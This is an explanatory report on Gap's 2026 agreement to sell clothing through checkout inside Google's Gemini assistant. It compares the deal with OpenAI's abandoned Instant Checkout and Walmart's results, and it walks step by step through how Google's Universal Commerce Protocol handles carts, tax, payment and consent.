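# Gap's deal with Google to sell clothes inside the Gemini assistant

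## The deal in brief and the terms needed to follow it

On 24 March 2026, at the retail trade conference Shoptalk Spring, Gap Inc. announced that shoppers would be able to buy its products in the Gemini app, which is Google's AI assistant, and in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. They would find and pay for items without opening any of the company's own sites. Gap Inc. is an American clothing company that owns Old Navy, Gap, Banana Republic and Athleta. According to Quartz, CNBC described the arrangement as the first of its kind among major fashion retailers.

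Gap Inc.'s press release (2026) said that customers "will be able to purchase products from Gap" in both services, but gave no starting date. Retail TouchPoints' *Gap Dives into AI Commerce with Checkout on Google Gemini* (2026), published the same day, said the brands would be shoppable "soon", while PYMNTS's *Gap Teams With Google for Agentic Clothing Shopping* said the partnership had already launched. Gap's own wording is the better guide here, but it is evidence only that the company planned the checkout, not that it was running on any given day.

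The industry calls this kind of shopping agentic commerce, in which an AI assistant finds products for a person and carries out some or all of the purchase. Gap's version depends on the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Google and several retail partners launched in January 2026 to let assistants and retailers' systems exchange product, checkout and order data. Gap signed up to UCP just as OpenAI was scaling back its plans for checkout inside ChatGPT.

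### Gap Inc.

Gap Inc. began in 1969 as a shop selling denim and records. The Gap brand is now its second largest. The company calls itself the largest specialty apparel company in the United States; a specialty retailer concentrates on one kind of goods. Gap Inc. (2026) reported net sales of $15.4 billion for the year to 31 January 2026, up 2%, and nearly 3,500 stores in about 35 countries. It runs 2,474 of them itself.

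Online sales made up 39% of Gap's total sales, about $6 billion, and grew 4% over the year while store sales grew 1%. In the quarter that includes Christmas, the online share reached 42%. Gap therefore already had a large online business when it agreed to sell through Google, and a purchase in Gemini could easily replace one the same person would have made on oldnavy.com.

The four brands are performing very differently. International Business Times' *Gap Stock Soars 16%* (2026) reports that the company's net sales rose 2% to $4 billion in the quarter to 31 October 2026. But comparable sales, which cover only stores and online channels open for at least a year, were flat. The Gap brand was growing quickly, while Athleta was shrinking.

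| Brand | Net sales, year to January 2026 | Comparable sales, same year | Comparable sales, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Navy | $8.7 billion | +3% | flat |
| Gap | $3.5 billion | +6% | +9% |
| Banana Republic | $1.9 billion | +3% | −3% |
| Athleta | $1.2 billion | −9% | −15% |

Gap's company-wide sales are a poor measure of the Google deal's results. The company now expects full-year net sales to be roughly flat, and a new sales channel would have to add about $150 million in a year to raise them by 1%. A weak season for dresses at Old Navy or unseasonable weather can hide an effect of that size.

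Gap's chief executive, Richard Dickson, told investors in prepared remarks on 28 May 2026 that the company had relaunched its loyalty programme as Encore and was moving its file of around 40 million customers onto it (Gap Inc., 2026). The old programme rewarded transactions, and Dickson described the new one as a broader way of keeping customers engaged. A customer file lets a retailer recognise returning shoppers and tailor offers to them, which is harder when the sale takes place on another company's platform.

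### Gemini and AI Mode

Google uses the name Gemini both for a family of AI models and for the app people use to talk to them. Gap is a business customer for the models and a seller in the app.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). A year earlier, the app had 650 million (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). The last count before Gap's announcement, for the final quarter of 2025, was just over 750 million.

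ChatGPT was nonetheless used more than Gemini in the United States. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore of how seven AI assistants share the total number of prompts, the messages people type to an assistant. Gemini's share of US prompts rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not publish its panel sizes or margins of error, so the exact shares are uncertain, but ChatGPT's lead in January was large enough that Gap is very unlikely to have picked Gemini for being the most used assistant in its home market.

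AI Mode answers questions typed into Google Search conversationally and takes follow-up questions. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026), who heads both Google and Alphabet, said that AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users by July 2026. He also said that Google had recently combined it with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in ordinary search results, into one search experience. *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, by Kanchwala, reported in October a figure from Pichai that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones. A clothing shopper who would type "black jeans" into a search box might ask AI Mode for "black high-waisted jeans under $50 that are long enough for someone six feet tall". The longer request gives the assistant far more detail to match against a catalogue and leaves room for fewer products in the answer.

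These user counts measure only the potential audience. They are worldwide, they overlap because many people use both services, and they include people who came to draft a letter or check a football score. Nobody can work out from them how many people have looked at or bought Gap's clothes.

### Three ways to buy a pair of jeans

Suppose that a shopper asks an assistant for dark straight-leg jeans under $50, and the assistant suggests a pair from Old Navy.

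In the oldest arrangement, the assistant supplies a link, and the shopper taps it, arrives at Old Navy's site, picks a size and pays there. Visits that reach a retailer's own site this way are called AI-referred traffic. Gap controls everything the shopper sees after the tap, so it can show a matching shirt, offer a discount or invite the shopper to join Encore. It also bears the risk that the shopper gives up between the product page and the payment form. Linking is still an enormous business for Google, and Pichai said in July that AI features in Search were sending billions of clicks to websites every week. That number covers websites of every kind, with no separate figure for shops.

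With in-chat checkout, which Gap promised in March, the shopper pays inside the assistant. *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail* (Pichai, 2026) gives the example of a shopper searching for a suitcase from the luggage company Monos. Monos can respond with a special price for new members or an immediate invitation to its loyalty scheme. A returning customer might see an offer based on past purchases, or a suggestion to add packing cubes. The shopper then pays with a few taps through Google Pay, without leaving the conversation. A shopper could buy Old Navy jeans the same way, without visiting Old Navy's site. Pichai was describing what the protocol allows, though, and a retailer can adopt in-chat checkout without offering all of those extras from the start.

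A shopper who never opens the retailer's product page never sees its size chart, and shoppers return jeans that do not fit. To address this, Gap also announced a tool from the software company Bold Metrics called the Agentic Sizing Protocol (ASP), which Gap's press release calls the Agent Sizing Protocol. According to Retail TouchPoints, the assistant calls on ASP when a shopper needs help with size, asks the shopper a few questions in ordinary conversation, and receives a recommended size with a remark such as "slightly snug in the waist".

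An assistant can also operate the retailer's site for the shopper. If the shopper tells it to order the Old Navy jeans in a 32-inch waist, the assistant opens the site in a browser, selects the size, puts the jeans in the cart, fills in the address, and either places the order or stops for the shopper's approval. This works even if the retailer hasn't joined any protocol, because the assistant uses the same pages and buttons as a human customer. But a redesigned page, a pop-up or a login check can stop the purchase halfway. The retailer may also have trouble telling the assistant's visit from a person's.

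These arrangements can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI, for instance, moved towards having shoppers pay inside retailers' own apps that plug into ChatGPT, which keeps the shopper in the chat window but returns the checkout to the retailer. Rijo reported in October that Google's AI agents would soon make bookings and purchases inside Search, but the word "agent" alone left the method unclear, since an agent can buy through a protocol or by navigating a website.

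### Who the seller is, and how retailers count a sale

The merchant of record is the legal seller, responsible for the charge, tax, delivery, returns and disputes. If jeans bought in Gemini arrive with a broken zip and Old Navy is the merchant of record, the shopper's claim is against Old Navy, not Google. Pichai said in January that the retailer keeps this role throughout a purchase made through UCP, which means the sale stays on the retailer's books. The role alone does not determine how much the retailer learns about the shopper or which products the assistant suggests.

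To sell a retailer's clothes, an assistant needs data on what is available. The retailer sends this to the platform in a product feed, a structured file of items, sizes, prices and stock. One line might read "Old Navy straight jeans, dark wash, 32 waist, $45, 14 in stock". The data goes out of date quickly, so an assistant using yesterday's file may offer a size that sold out overnight. Google keeps its own collection of product information, the Shopping Graph, which supplies both Search and the Gemini app. Pichai said it had more than 50 billion listings, with over 2 billion refreshed every hour.

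Retailers judge online traffic mainly by two measures. The conversion rate is the share of visits that end in a purchase: if 1,000 people visit Old Navy's site and 30 buy, the rate is 3%. Revenue per visit is total sales divided by the number of visits, which comes to the same thing as the conversion rate multiplied by the average order value. If those 30 orders average $80, the site takes $2,400, and

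revenue per visit = 3% × $80 = $2.40.

Visitors who convert at a higher rate can still bring in less revenue per visit. If visitors from an AI assistant convert at 4% and each buyer spends $50, they bring in $2.00 per visit, less than the ordinary visitors in the example, who convert at a lower rate.

In-chat checkout distorts both measures because a purchase completed inside the assistant involves no visit to the retailer's site. If 10 of the 30 buyers among the same 1,000 visitors order the same goods in Gemini instead, the site has 990 visits and 20 orders. Its conversion rate drops to about 2% and its revenue per visit to about $1.62, even though the company has sold just as much as before. It would also be a mistake to treat a retailer's strong results from AI-referred traffic as evidence of sales inside the chat, because those results cover only people who followed a link and paid on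 the retailer's site.

### Google as a supplier before it was a shop window

Gap was a Google customer well before it planned to sell through Gemini. On 9 October 2025, the two companies announced a multi-year agreement between Gap and Google Cloud, the division that rents computing power and AI tools to businesses. The announcement did not give the price or the number of years (Google Cloud, 2025). The products involved include the Gemini models; Vertex AI, a platform for building and running AI applications; and BigQuery, a data warehouse where a company can store and analyse its records together.

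Most of the intended uses were internal. Gap expected AI tools to speed up design, planning and pricing, and to help its employees make decisions. Baker Retailing Center's *Gap Partners with Google Cloud to Advance AI Strategy*, a short summary from the Wharton School, describes the aims in much the same way. Gap also wanted more personal recommendations for customers and better-targeted marketing, the aims closest to the later deal. It was already using Google's advertising service to place ads and run campaigns. The announcement contained no results, only the benefits Gap hoped for when it signed.

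Chief technology officer Sven Gerjets said at the time that Gap was building its "future technology roadmap" around AI. When Gap presented the shopping deal five months later, it described its rebuilt systems as resting on "unified Google Cloud data". The earlier work plausibly made the shopping deal easier, since a retailer needs accurate and organized data on prices, stock and products before an outside assistant can take orders. Gap pays Google for tools under the cloud contract, while in the shopping deal it sells to customers inside Google's assistant. This gives Google a say in how shoppers find Gap's clothes, in addition to its role in running the systems behind them.

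## September 2025 to March 2026: OpenAI tries checkout inside ChatGPT and pulls back

Six months before Gap announced its plans for Gemini, OpenAI launched a similar service inside ChatGPT. Instant Checkout, released on 29 September 2025, let people in the United States pay for an item without leaving the conversation. The first sellers came from Etsy, an online marketplace known for handmade goods. OpenAI said in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that more than a million merchants on Shopify, whose software runs online shops, were "coming soon", including the clothing brands Skims, Spanx and Vuori. Shoppers could buy only one item at a time, but OpenAI said it would add multi-item carts next.

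Two weeks later, on 14 October, Walmart (2025) announced that its customers, and members of its warehouse chain Sam's Club, would "soon" be able to buy through Instant Checkout. It put its first products on sale there in November.

OpenAI charged sellers what it called a small fee on each completed purchase, and shoppers paid nothing extra. OpenAI did not publish the rate, but according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*, it planned to take a percentage of each sale. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, many of whom paid nothing, and Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) presented the feature as a way to make money from them. But a percentage fee would bring in substantial revenue only if shoppers bought a great deal. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, OpenAI would have to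 handle $50 billion of purchases to earn $1 billion.

OpenAI also said that the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed, and that items with Instant Checkout got no preference. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT took into account whether each had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. A shop reselling other companies' goods therefore had some reason to join even if it expected few sales in the chat.

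### How a purchase worked

Instant Checkout ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a standard that any assistant or retailer could adopt. OpenAI published ACP the same day with the payments company Stripe. In *How OpenAI and Stripe's latest move could blow up online shopping*, Michelle Fradin, who led product work on ChatGPT, told Goldman (2025) that OpenAI had made ACP open, even though competitors could use it, so that merchants wouldn't have to build a separate connection for every assistant.

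Suppose that a shopper wants a vase for about $40. The purchase runs as follows:

1. The seller supplies a product feed with descriptions, prices and stock. Fradin said that up-to-date, detailed information gave a product the best chance of appearing, and that some brands were sending more detail than they published on their own sites.
2. The shopper describes the vase, and ChatGPT shows some that match. If the seller accepts Instant Checkout, the shopper can tap "Buy" and confirm the order, the delivery details and the means of payment.
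3. Stripe issues a Shared Payment Token, a digital stand-in for the shopper's card. Stripe limits each token to one merchant and one cart total, so a token for the vase is useless at another shop or for a $200 lamp.
4. ChatGPT sends the order and the token to the seller's own system. The seller never receives the card details from ChatGPT.
5. The seller accepts or declines the order. If it accepts, it charges the shopper through Stripe or another payment company.
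6. The seller ships the vase, pays the sales tax to the authorities and deals with any return.

The seller is the merchant of record throughout, as under Google's protocol, and ChatGPT only passes messages between the two sides.

OpenAI said a merchant that already used Stripe could turn on these payments with a single line of code. The first step, supplying a product feed, was much harder. If the feed was out of date, a shopper could go through the whole checkout and then have the seller decline the order.

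### Why so few shops joined

By January 2026 OpenAI was well behind its plan. *OpenAI's Shopping Ambitions Hit Messy Data Reality*, an article by Gehan on the technology news site The Information, reported that trouble with product data was stopping OpenAI from offering checkout for most of the shops it had promised to add. Two people with knowledge of the work told Gehan that OpenAI, Shopify and Stripe were trying to standardise how merchants described their goods.

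According to the research firm eMarketer, such data can go wrong when a retailer marks an item as on backorder, meaning it can be ordered but hasn't arrived, and an assistant treats it as in stock. The price may also differ between systems. According to eMarketer's *OpenAI's retail push highlights AI's data integration hurdle*, a Shopify merchant with about $300 million in annual sales applied to join the checkout trial. When its chief executive asked about the application, Shopify's representative said the rollout was going slowly. A merchant of that size would presumably have been welcome, so the delay is hard to attribute to a lack of interest among sellers.

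Another research firm, Forrester, described a related planning problem in *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*. Retailers often decide which goods to sell through which channel and set stock aside for each, but ChatGPT usually had only the list of what was for sale on a retailer's site. As a result, Forrester said, assistants displayed out-of-stock items and exclusive products that retailers had never meant to sell there.

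The number of Shopify merchants that got through is uncertain. The Information put it at a dozen. Shopify told Forrester in about early February that it was closer to 30 and rising. Retail Systems traces the figure of a dozen to a talk on 3 March by Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, and says the figure covered sales through Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as well as ChatGPT. The later count is lower, so the companies may have been counting different things. Even 30 merchants would be 0.003% of the million that OpenAI had announced.

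Google had less of this problem. The Information pointed out in January that Google already had product data and relationships with retailers through its search advertising business, and that many shoppers had payment details saved in Google Pay. This gives retailers such as Gap a reason to prefer Google for in-chat checkout, but it doesn't show that shoppers want to buy that way.

### The retreat in March

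OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Information that checkout would now happen inside apps that plug into ChatGPT. On 6 March the company told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that "Instant Checkout is moving to Apps, where purchases can happen more seamlessly." ACP would continue.

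The Information called the reasons for the change "unclear", but it quoted a person familiar with the project who said OpenAI staff had noticed people researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there. This is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from one anonymous source and users could not buy from shops that had not yet joined.

Etsy's experience makes the claim more believable. Millions of Etsy items were available through Instant Checkout from the start, but a spokesperson told Modern Retail (*What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, 2026) that the feature had not brought Etsy a large volume of sales. The shortage of merchants cannot explain that result. ChatGPT was still useful to Etsy for bringing visitors to its own site. Forrester's research in March likewise found that, among regular users of AI assistants in the United States, Britain and Canada, completing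 a purchase was the least common of the uses it asked about.

Missing features made the checkout less attractive to shoppers and retailers. *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps* (Mishra, 2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI had not fully delivered baskets with several items or links to loyalty schemes, both of which Google had just added. An executive at a large specialty retailer had told Modern Retail in October that Instant Checkout also needed live stock data, coupons, promotions and collection from stores. The executive wanted to collect customer data too. Etsy's spokesperson similarly told CNBC that Instant Checkout mostly gave the company information about a shopper only after the purchase, whereas an app could provide it earlier.

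These complaints matter especially for clothing retailers. If a checkout ignored promotions and loyalty schemes, Gap's regular shoppers would have to pay more or give up their points.

OpenAI gave its own explanation on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), writing that its first attempt had lacked "the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". It said it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. That fits the complaints about baskets and loyalty schemes, but OpenAI did not mention the weak sales or the poor product data.

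OpenAI kept working on payments. In November 2026 it launched a wallet that lets its AI agents pay on retailers' websites without seeing the shopper's card details (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). At first, only US subscribers to its Pro plan could use the wallet.

### Walmart's result

Walmart supplied the only public figure that compares checkout inside ChatGPT with checkout on a retailer's site. Daniel Danker, the executive in charge of its AI and product design, told WIRED in March 2026 that the conversion rate inside ChatGPT was one-third of the rate when shoppers clicked through to Walmart's website, and he called the experience "unsatisfying". Goodwin reports in *Walmart: ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than website* that the comparison covered about 200,000 products, which Walmart had offered through Instant Checkout since November. If OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March,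 the trial lasted about four months at most, including the Christmas season.

Danker blamed the limit of one item per order. He said customers feared they would "receive five boxes when they actually just want it all in one". Many already had other things in a Walmart cart and did not want to pay for one item separately. If he is right, the result reflects a poorly designed checkout more than a general reluctance to pay inside a chat. It would then be weaker evidence about Google's version, which allows several items in a basket.

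Walmart did not randomly assign shoppers to the in-chat checkout or its own site. The people who clicked through may have been readier to buy, or more likely to have a Walmart account with a saved card and address. The products may also have differed. Modern Retail describes the lower rate as applying to "the selection sold directly inside the chatbot", compared with items that required a click. If that selection held more items that people browse without buying, its conversion rate would have been lower even with checkout on Walmart's site.

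The figure also depends on what Walmart counted as a visit. Suppose 1,000 ChatGPT users see a lamp they can buy in the chat, and 10 of them buy it. Another 1,000 see a similar lamp with a link to Walmart's site, and 300 of them follow the link and 9 buy the lamp.

| | Saw the lamp | Visited the site | Bought | Buyers as a share of visitors | Buyers as a share of all who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
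| Checkout in the chat | 1,000 | none | 10 | does not apply | 1.0% |
| Link to Walmart's site | 1,000 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 0.9% |

With these invented numbers, Walmart could truthfully report that its site converts three times as well as the chat (3% against 1%), even though the chat sold more lamps. Danker's ratio does not rule this out, because it came without the underlying rates or the number of sales.

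Walmart's decision to leave Instant Checkout suggests that its fuller internal data were disappointing too, since it had good reason to want a high-profile partnership to work. But Danker had already called Instant Checkout "a very temporary moment in time" at an investor conference on 4 March, and he gave WIRED the figure just as Walmart was promoting its own replacement. This version of in-chat checkout probably worked badly for Walmart. The size of the difference is much less certain, and it may not carry over to a clothing company whose customers often want a single pair of jeans.

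### 24 March 2026

The replacement was Sparky, Walmart's own AI shopping assistant, which had been on its website and in its mobile app since 2025. On 24 March Walmart put Sparky inside ChatGPT as an app. A shopper signs in with a Walmart account and sees the same cart as on Walmart's site (Albu, 2026, *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*). Walmart then takes the payment in its own system. An item found in ChatGPT joins the rest of the order, which addresses the problem of the five boxes.

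The app worked only in web browsers on the first day, with versions for phones to follow. Walmart also planned to bring Sparky to Gemini in April.

Walmart has since said that using Sparky leads to 40% larger baskets, as Best (2026) reported in November in *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals*. People planning a big shop may be more likely to ask an assistant for help, which would produce larger baskets even if Sparky had no effect. Basket size is also a different measure from conversion rate, so the 40% cannot be compared with the result from Instant Checkout.

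For other retailers, OpenAI made ChatGPT more like a catalogue. Its 24 March update let people browse products as pictures, compare them side by side and upload a photo to find similar items. Merchants would use ACP to send product feeds and promotions, and Target, Sephora and Nordstrom were among those already connected. Shopify's merchants would appear too, but shoppers would pay on the merchant's own site, in a browser window inside the ChatGPT app.

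*OpenAI's Shift to Shopping Apps Faces Even More Hurdles* (Gehan and Muppidi) reported that OpenAI still had to persuade retailers to build apps for ChatGPT and shoppers to buy through them. According to eMarketer's *ChatGPT pivots to third-party apps in checkout retreat*, only the grocery delivery company Instacart's app, out of roughly a hundred then in ChatGPT, allowed payment inside the app. But Modern Retail reported that Instacart also sent shoppers to its website to pay.

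Gap announced its Gemini deal on the same day. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* compared Walmart, which was taking its checkout back from an AI company, with Gap, which had agreed to let shoppers pay inside Google's assistant.

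## January 2026: Google's protocol for buying through an AI assistant, step by step

Google released its own standard while OpenAI was still struggling to connect shops to ChatGPT. It launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) on 11 January 2026 at the conference of the National Retail Federation, an American trade association. Google had developed UCP with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and more than 20 companies endorsed it. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) lists the retailers Best Buy, Macy's, The Home Depot and Zalando among the endorsers, along with payment companies such as Visa, Mastercard, Adyen and Stripe.

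Etsy, Shopify, Walmart and Stripe were already working with OpenAI, so supporting UCP did not show that a company had chosen Google over OpenAI. Handa and Gupta did not name Gap among the endorsers, but the UCP website now lists it. The listing is evidence that Gap supports the standard, but not that its clothes are on sale in Gemini.

Google publishes UCP under an open-source licence. A committee called the Tech Council steers its development. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council in April 2026, alongside Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair. But PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, noted in September that Google was still the main contributor and had not handed the project to an independent foundation. It also expects most merchants to encounter only Google's implementation. For a retailer like Gap, Google's own requirements therefore matter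 as much as the text of the standard.

### One connection instead of many

Without a shared standard, every retailer has to build a separate connection to every assistant. PPC Land gives the example of fifty shopping services and fifty retailers, which would need 2,500 connections (50 × 50). If they all use one standard, each company builds its own side once, for a total of 100 implementations. Rival standards reduce this benefit, because a retailer that wants to sell through both Gemini and ChatGPT may have to support both UCP and ACP. A standard also can't correct a wrong price or stock count in a retailer's records, the kind of problem that had held OpenAI back.

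A retailer that adopts UCP publishes a profile, a machine-readable file at a standard location on its web server. The profile lists the ways the retailer accepts payment and its capabilities, such as checkout, carts, order tracking and account linking. It can also list extensions to these capabilities, such as the discount extension, which lets a checkout accept promotional codes.

The assistant also has a profile listing the features it supports, and it sends the retailer a link to this profile with each request. The retailer's server compares the profile with its own and uses only the features both sides support. If a shop offers checkout, discount codes and account linking, and the assistant can handle everything except discount codes, the purchase can still go ahead without them. Two retailers can therefore both support UCP but offer shoppers very different services.

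PPC Land reports that the analysis company Originality.ai scanned more than 3 million websites in May 2026 and detected a UCP profile on only 26, none of which belonged to the standard's developers or endorsers. PPC Land attributes this partly to Google not requiring merchants to host their own connection point, although Google's setup guide does ask retailers for the address of their profile. The scan suggests that few shops had adopted UCP independently, but it does not reliably show which retailers were selling through Google.

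Under the standard, any assistant can approach any retailer without registering first. But Google's checkout is open only to "select merchants", according to its help page. A retailer needs an account with Merchant Center, the service through which shops send Google their product data. According to Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center*, the retailer then tests its connection, agrees to additional terms and waits for Google's support team to review the work. Merchant Center also includes an analytics page where the retailer can follow shoppers through each stage of checkout, so it can measure its results without publishing them.

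### A $60 hoodie, message by message

Gap has not published its own integration, so the example below follows Google's general instructions for the version of UCP dated 8 April 2026, two weeks after Gap's announcement. The hoodie, shipping charges and tax rates are made up. The example assumes that the shopper has not linked an account with the retailer and that only the hoodie is taxable.

The shopper asks Gemini for a heavy grey hoodie under $70 and picks one in medium. In the retailer's product feed, each size and colour is a separate item with its own ID, and a group number links the versions. Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account* shows the format with a small red T-shirt and a medium blue one. Choosing medium therefore selects a specific item ID, so the retailer's system does not have to interpret the shopper's words. The retailer must also mark the item as eligible for checkout,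 or Google will not show a "Buy" button.

When the shopper taps "Buy now", Google asks the retailer's server to open a checkout session, a temporary record of the purchase. According to Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*, this first message contains the item ID, the quantity and the shopper's city, state and ZIP code, but not the shopper's name or street address. The retailer's server replies with the $60 price, a choice of ground shipping for $5 or express for $15, and $4.80 in estimated tax at 8%. With ground shipping, the total is $69.80. The reply also marks the session as incomplete and lists the missing details.

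If the hoodie sold out overnight, the server returns an out-of-stock error and no session opens. The retailer's live stock data overrides an out-of-date product feed.

The shopper then decides to send the hoodie to a sister in another state. Google sends an update with the new city, state and ZIP code, and the retailer's server recalculates. Shipping is now $6 and tax, at 9%, is $5.40, which brings the total to $71.40.

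| | First address | Sister's address | Refund after return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoodie | $60.00 | $60.00 | −$60.00 |
| Ground shipping | $5.00 | $6.00 | none |
| Tax | $4.80 | $5.40 | −$5.40 |
| Total | $69.80 | $71.40 | −$65.40 |

Next the shopper taps "Pay with GPay". Google sends the buyer's name, email address and phone number, and the sister's full address, only after that tap. The retailer's server rechecks the shipping and tax and marks the session as ready to complete. If the shopper gives up before tapping, the retailer has a ZIP code but no email address, so it cannot send the usual abandoned-cart reminder.

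Google then asks the retailer to complete the purchase. The request contains the payment credential, the billing address and information that helps detect fraud, such as the shopper's IP address. The retailer charges $71.40 through its payment processor, marks the session as completed, and returns an order number with a link to the order on its own site. It must also email the shopper a confirmation.

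Some purchases can't finish this way. A retailer might require extra checks on a first purchase or an expensive order. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* specification, the retailer then supplies a link so the shopper can finish on the retailer's own site. The checkout page there should open with the shopper's choices already in place.

After the sale, Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* requires the retailer to update Google when it confirms the order, when the hoodie leaves the warehouse and when the hoodie arrives. The shipping update includes a tracking number and link. Google uses these updates to show the shopper the order's progress on a page called "My orders".

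The hoodie is too small, so the shopper follows the order link and arranges a return on the retailer's site. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Order Capability* specification lets a shopper authorise an assistant to handle returns, but Google asks retailers with account linking to support only the permissions to manage checkouts and read orders. When the hoodie comes back, the retailer refunds $65.40 to the card, keeping the shipping charge in this example. It then sends Google an adjustment showing one item returned and −$65.40, and the package appears as "Refunded" on the "My orders" page.

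### How the messages travel

Google and the retailer exchange all these messages as ordinary web requests, in a style called REST. UCP also works over two standards designed for AI systems, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A).

MCP gives an AI model a common way to use outside tools. Shopify's *Checkout MCP* lets an agent open and manage a checkout this way. A2A lets AI agents communicate with each other, so a shopper's assistant could deal with a retailer's agent. Both carry the same kind of checkout information as REST. The hoodie purchase needs neither, and a retailer can sell in Gemini without building its own AI agent.

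### How Google Pay passes on the card

Google Pay supplies the card details, and the retailer's payment processor, such as Adyen or Stripe, processes the payment. The shopper has already saved a card and delivery addresses in Google Wallet. The retailer states in its profile and checkout replies that it accepts Google Pay, and names the card networks and processor it uses.

When the shopper pays for the hoodie, Google encrypts the card details. The retailer passes the encrypted data to its processor, which charges the card and returns the result to the retailer. According to Google, large retailers that meet the card industry's strictest security standard can decrypt the details and deal with the card networks themselves.

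According to Google's help page, the checkout uses the actual card number stored in Google Wallet. *Accept a payment via Google AI*, a guide from the payment company Checkout.com, also lists this as the only supported type of Google Pay payment. When people tap a phone in a shop, Google Pay generally uses a substitute number tied to that phone. A thief could do much more with the real number, so the checkout depends heavily on the encryption.

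Handa and Gupta's sample shop accepts both Google Pay and Shop Pay, which is Shopify's payment service. UCP also lets other companies add their own payment methods. Google chose Google Pay for its own assistant, so people who already use Google Wallet can pay quickly, but others have to set up Google Pay first.

### Proof that the shopper agreed

A language model can misunderstand a request, so UCP limits what an assistant may do at checkout. The assistant can fill the cart and choose an address, but it must then send the shopper to a fixed screen that shows the order accurately, where the shopper reviews and confirms it. In the hoodie example, this is the screen with the "Pay with GPay" button.

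The rule has an exception for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for proving that a person authorised a payment made by an AI agent. A shopper might tell an assistant to buy the hoodie if its price falls below $45, then go to bed. Without AP2, the assistant would have to wait for the shopper to confirm the order.

AP2 relies on digital signatures and on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing the data in any way produces a different hash. For the hoodie order, the process would work as follows:

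1. The retailer signs the details of the checkout, including the item and the $71.40 total.
2. The shopper consents, either to this purchase or to limits set in advance.
3. The assistant's system creates two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate contains the hash of the order, and the payment mandate authorises the payment.
4. The retailer verifies the checkout mandate, and its payment processor verifies the payment mandate.
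5. If both are valid, the processor takes the payment.

If someone raised the total to $76.40 after the shopper agreed, the hash would no longer match and the retailer's check would fail. The system helps less if the assistant chose the wrong size before the retailer signed the order, because the mandates would then be valid proof of a purchase the shopper did not want.

Handa and Gupta wrote in January that every authorisation under UCP "is backed by cryptographic proof of user consent". But the specification doesn't require this proof for every purchase, because AP2 is an optional extension. Google's standard instructions rely on the shopper's tap and the Google Pay credential. Gap has not said whether its integration uses AP2.

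### Whose checkout the shopper sees

The hoodie purchase uses native checkout, in which Google displays the payment screen and the retailer's server supplies the prices, delivery options and tax. Google's *Checkout Integration* requires retailers to build native checkout before they can sell through in-chat checkout.

A retailer can also offer embedded checkout, which shows the retailer's own checkout page in a frame inside Google's service. This suits products that Google's standard screen can't handle, such as a jacket with a custom monogram. Google allows only approved merchants to use it. The retailer can let Google supply the shopper's saved address and payment details, so the shopper still doesn't have to type them in.

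Embedded checkout gives the retailer control over the design, within limits. Google's *Embedded checkout* tells retailers to remove links that would take the shopper elsewhere, such as a "Continue Shopping" link to the home page. The checkout frame opens in a temporary private session, so a shopper already signed in on the retailer's site would not be signed in there. The retailer's page can't request the payment credential by itself, because Google releases it only after the shopper takes an action such as tapping a button.

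Merchant Center now offers retailers a simpler way to use UCP, in which shoppers build a cart on Google and transfer it to the retailer's site to pay. A retailer that says it has "integrated with UCP" therefore may not offer checkout inside the chat. Gap was more specific in March, when it promised that shoppers could buy without visiting its sites.

### Recognising a regular customer

In the hoodie example, the retailer treats the shopper as a guest, even if they are a longtime customer. With account linking, the shopper signs in once to their account with the retailer and gives Google permission to use it for checkouts and to read orders. Google receives a digital token, not the shopper's password, and includes the token in later requests so the retailer can recognize the shopper.

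The retailer can then apply the customer's usual benefits. If members get free shipping, the hoodie order drops from $71.40 to $65.40. Google requires retailers that don't offer account linking to support guest purchases, so customers don't have to join a loyalty scheme to buy.

An assistant can also tell the retailer that a shopper belongs to a scheme without supplying proof. The retailer may show a provisional discount, but it must verify the membership or remove the discount before completing the order. Student discounts work the same way, so a shopper may see the lower price before proving they are a student.

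On 19 March 2026, *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates* (Gupta, 2026) announced optional support for carts with several items from one shop and for live product details from a retailer's catalogue. It also promoted account linking as a way to give shoppers member prices and free shipping. Five days later, Gap announced its plans for Gemini. The timing helps explain UCP's appeal to a company with a large loyalty programme, but the features were optional, and Google's checkout did not necessarily use them yet. PPC Land dates Google's addition of carts with several items to 20 May.

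### Google's earlier agentic checkout

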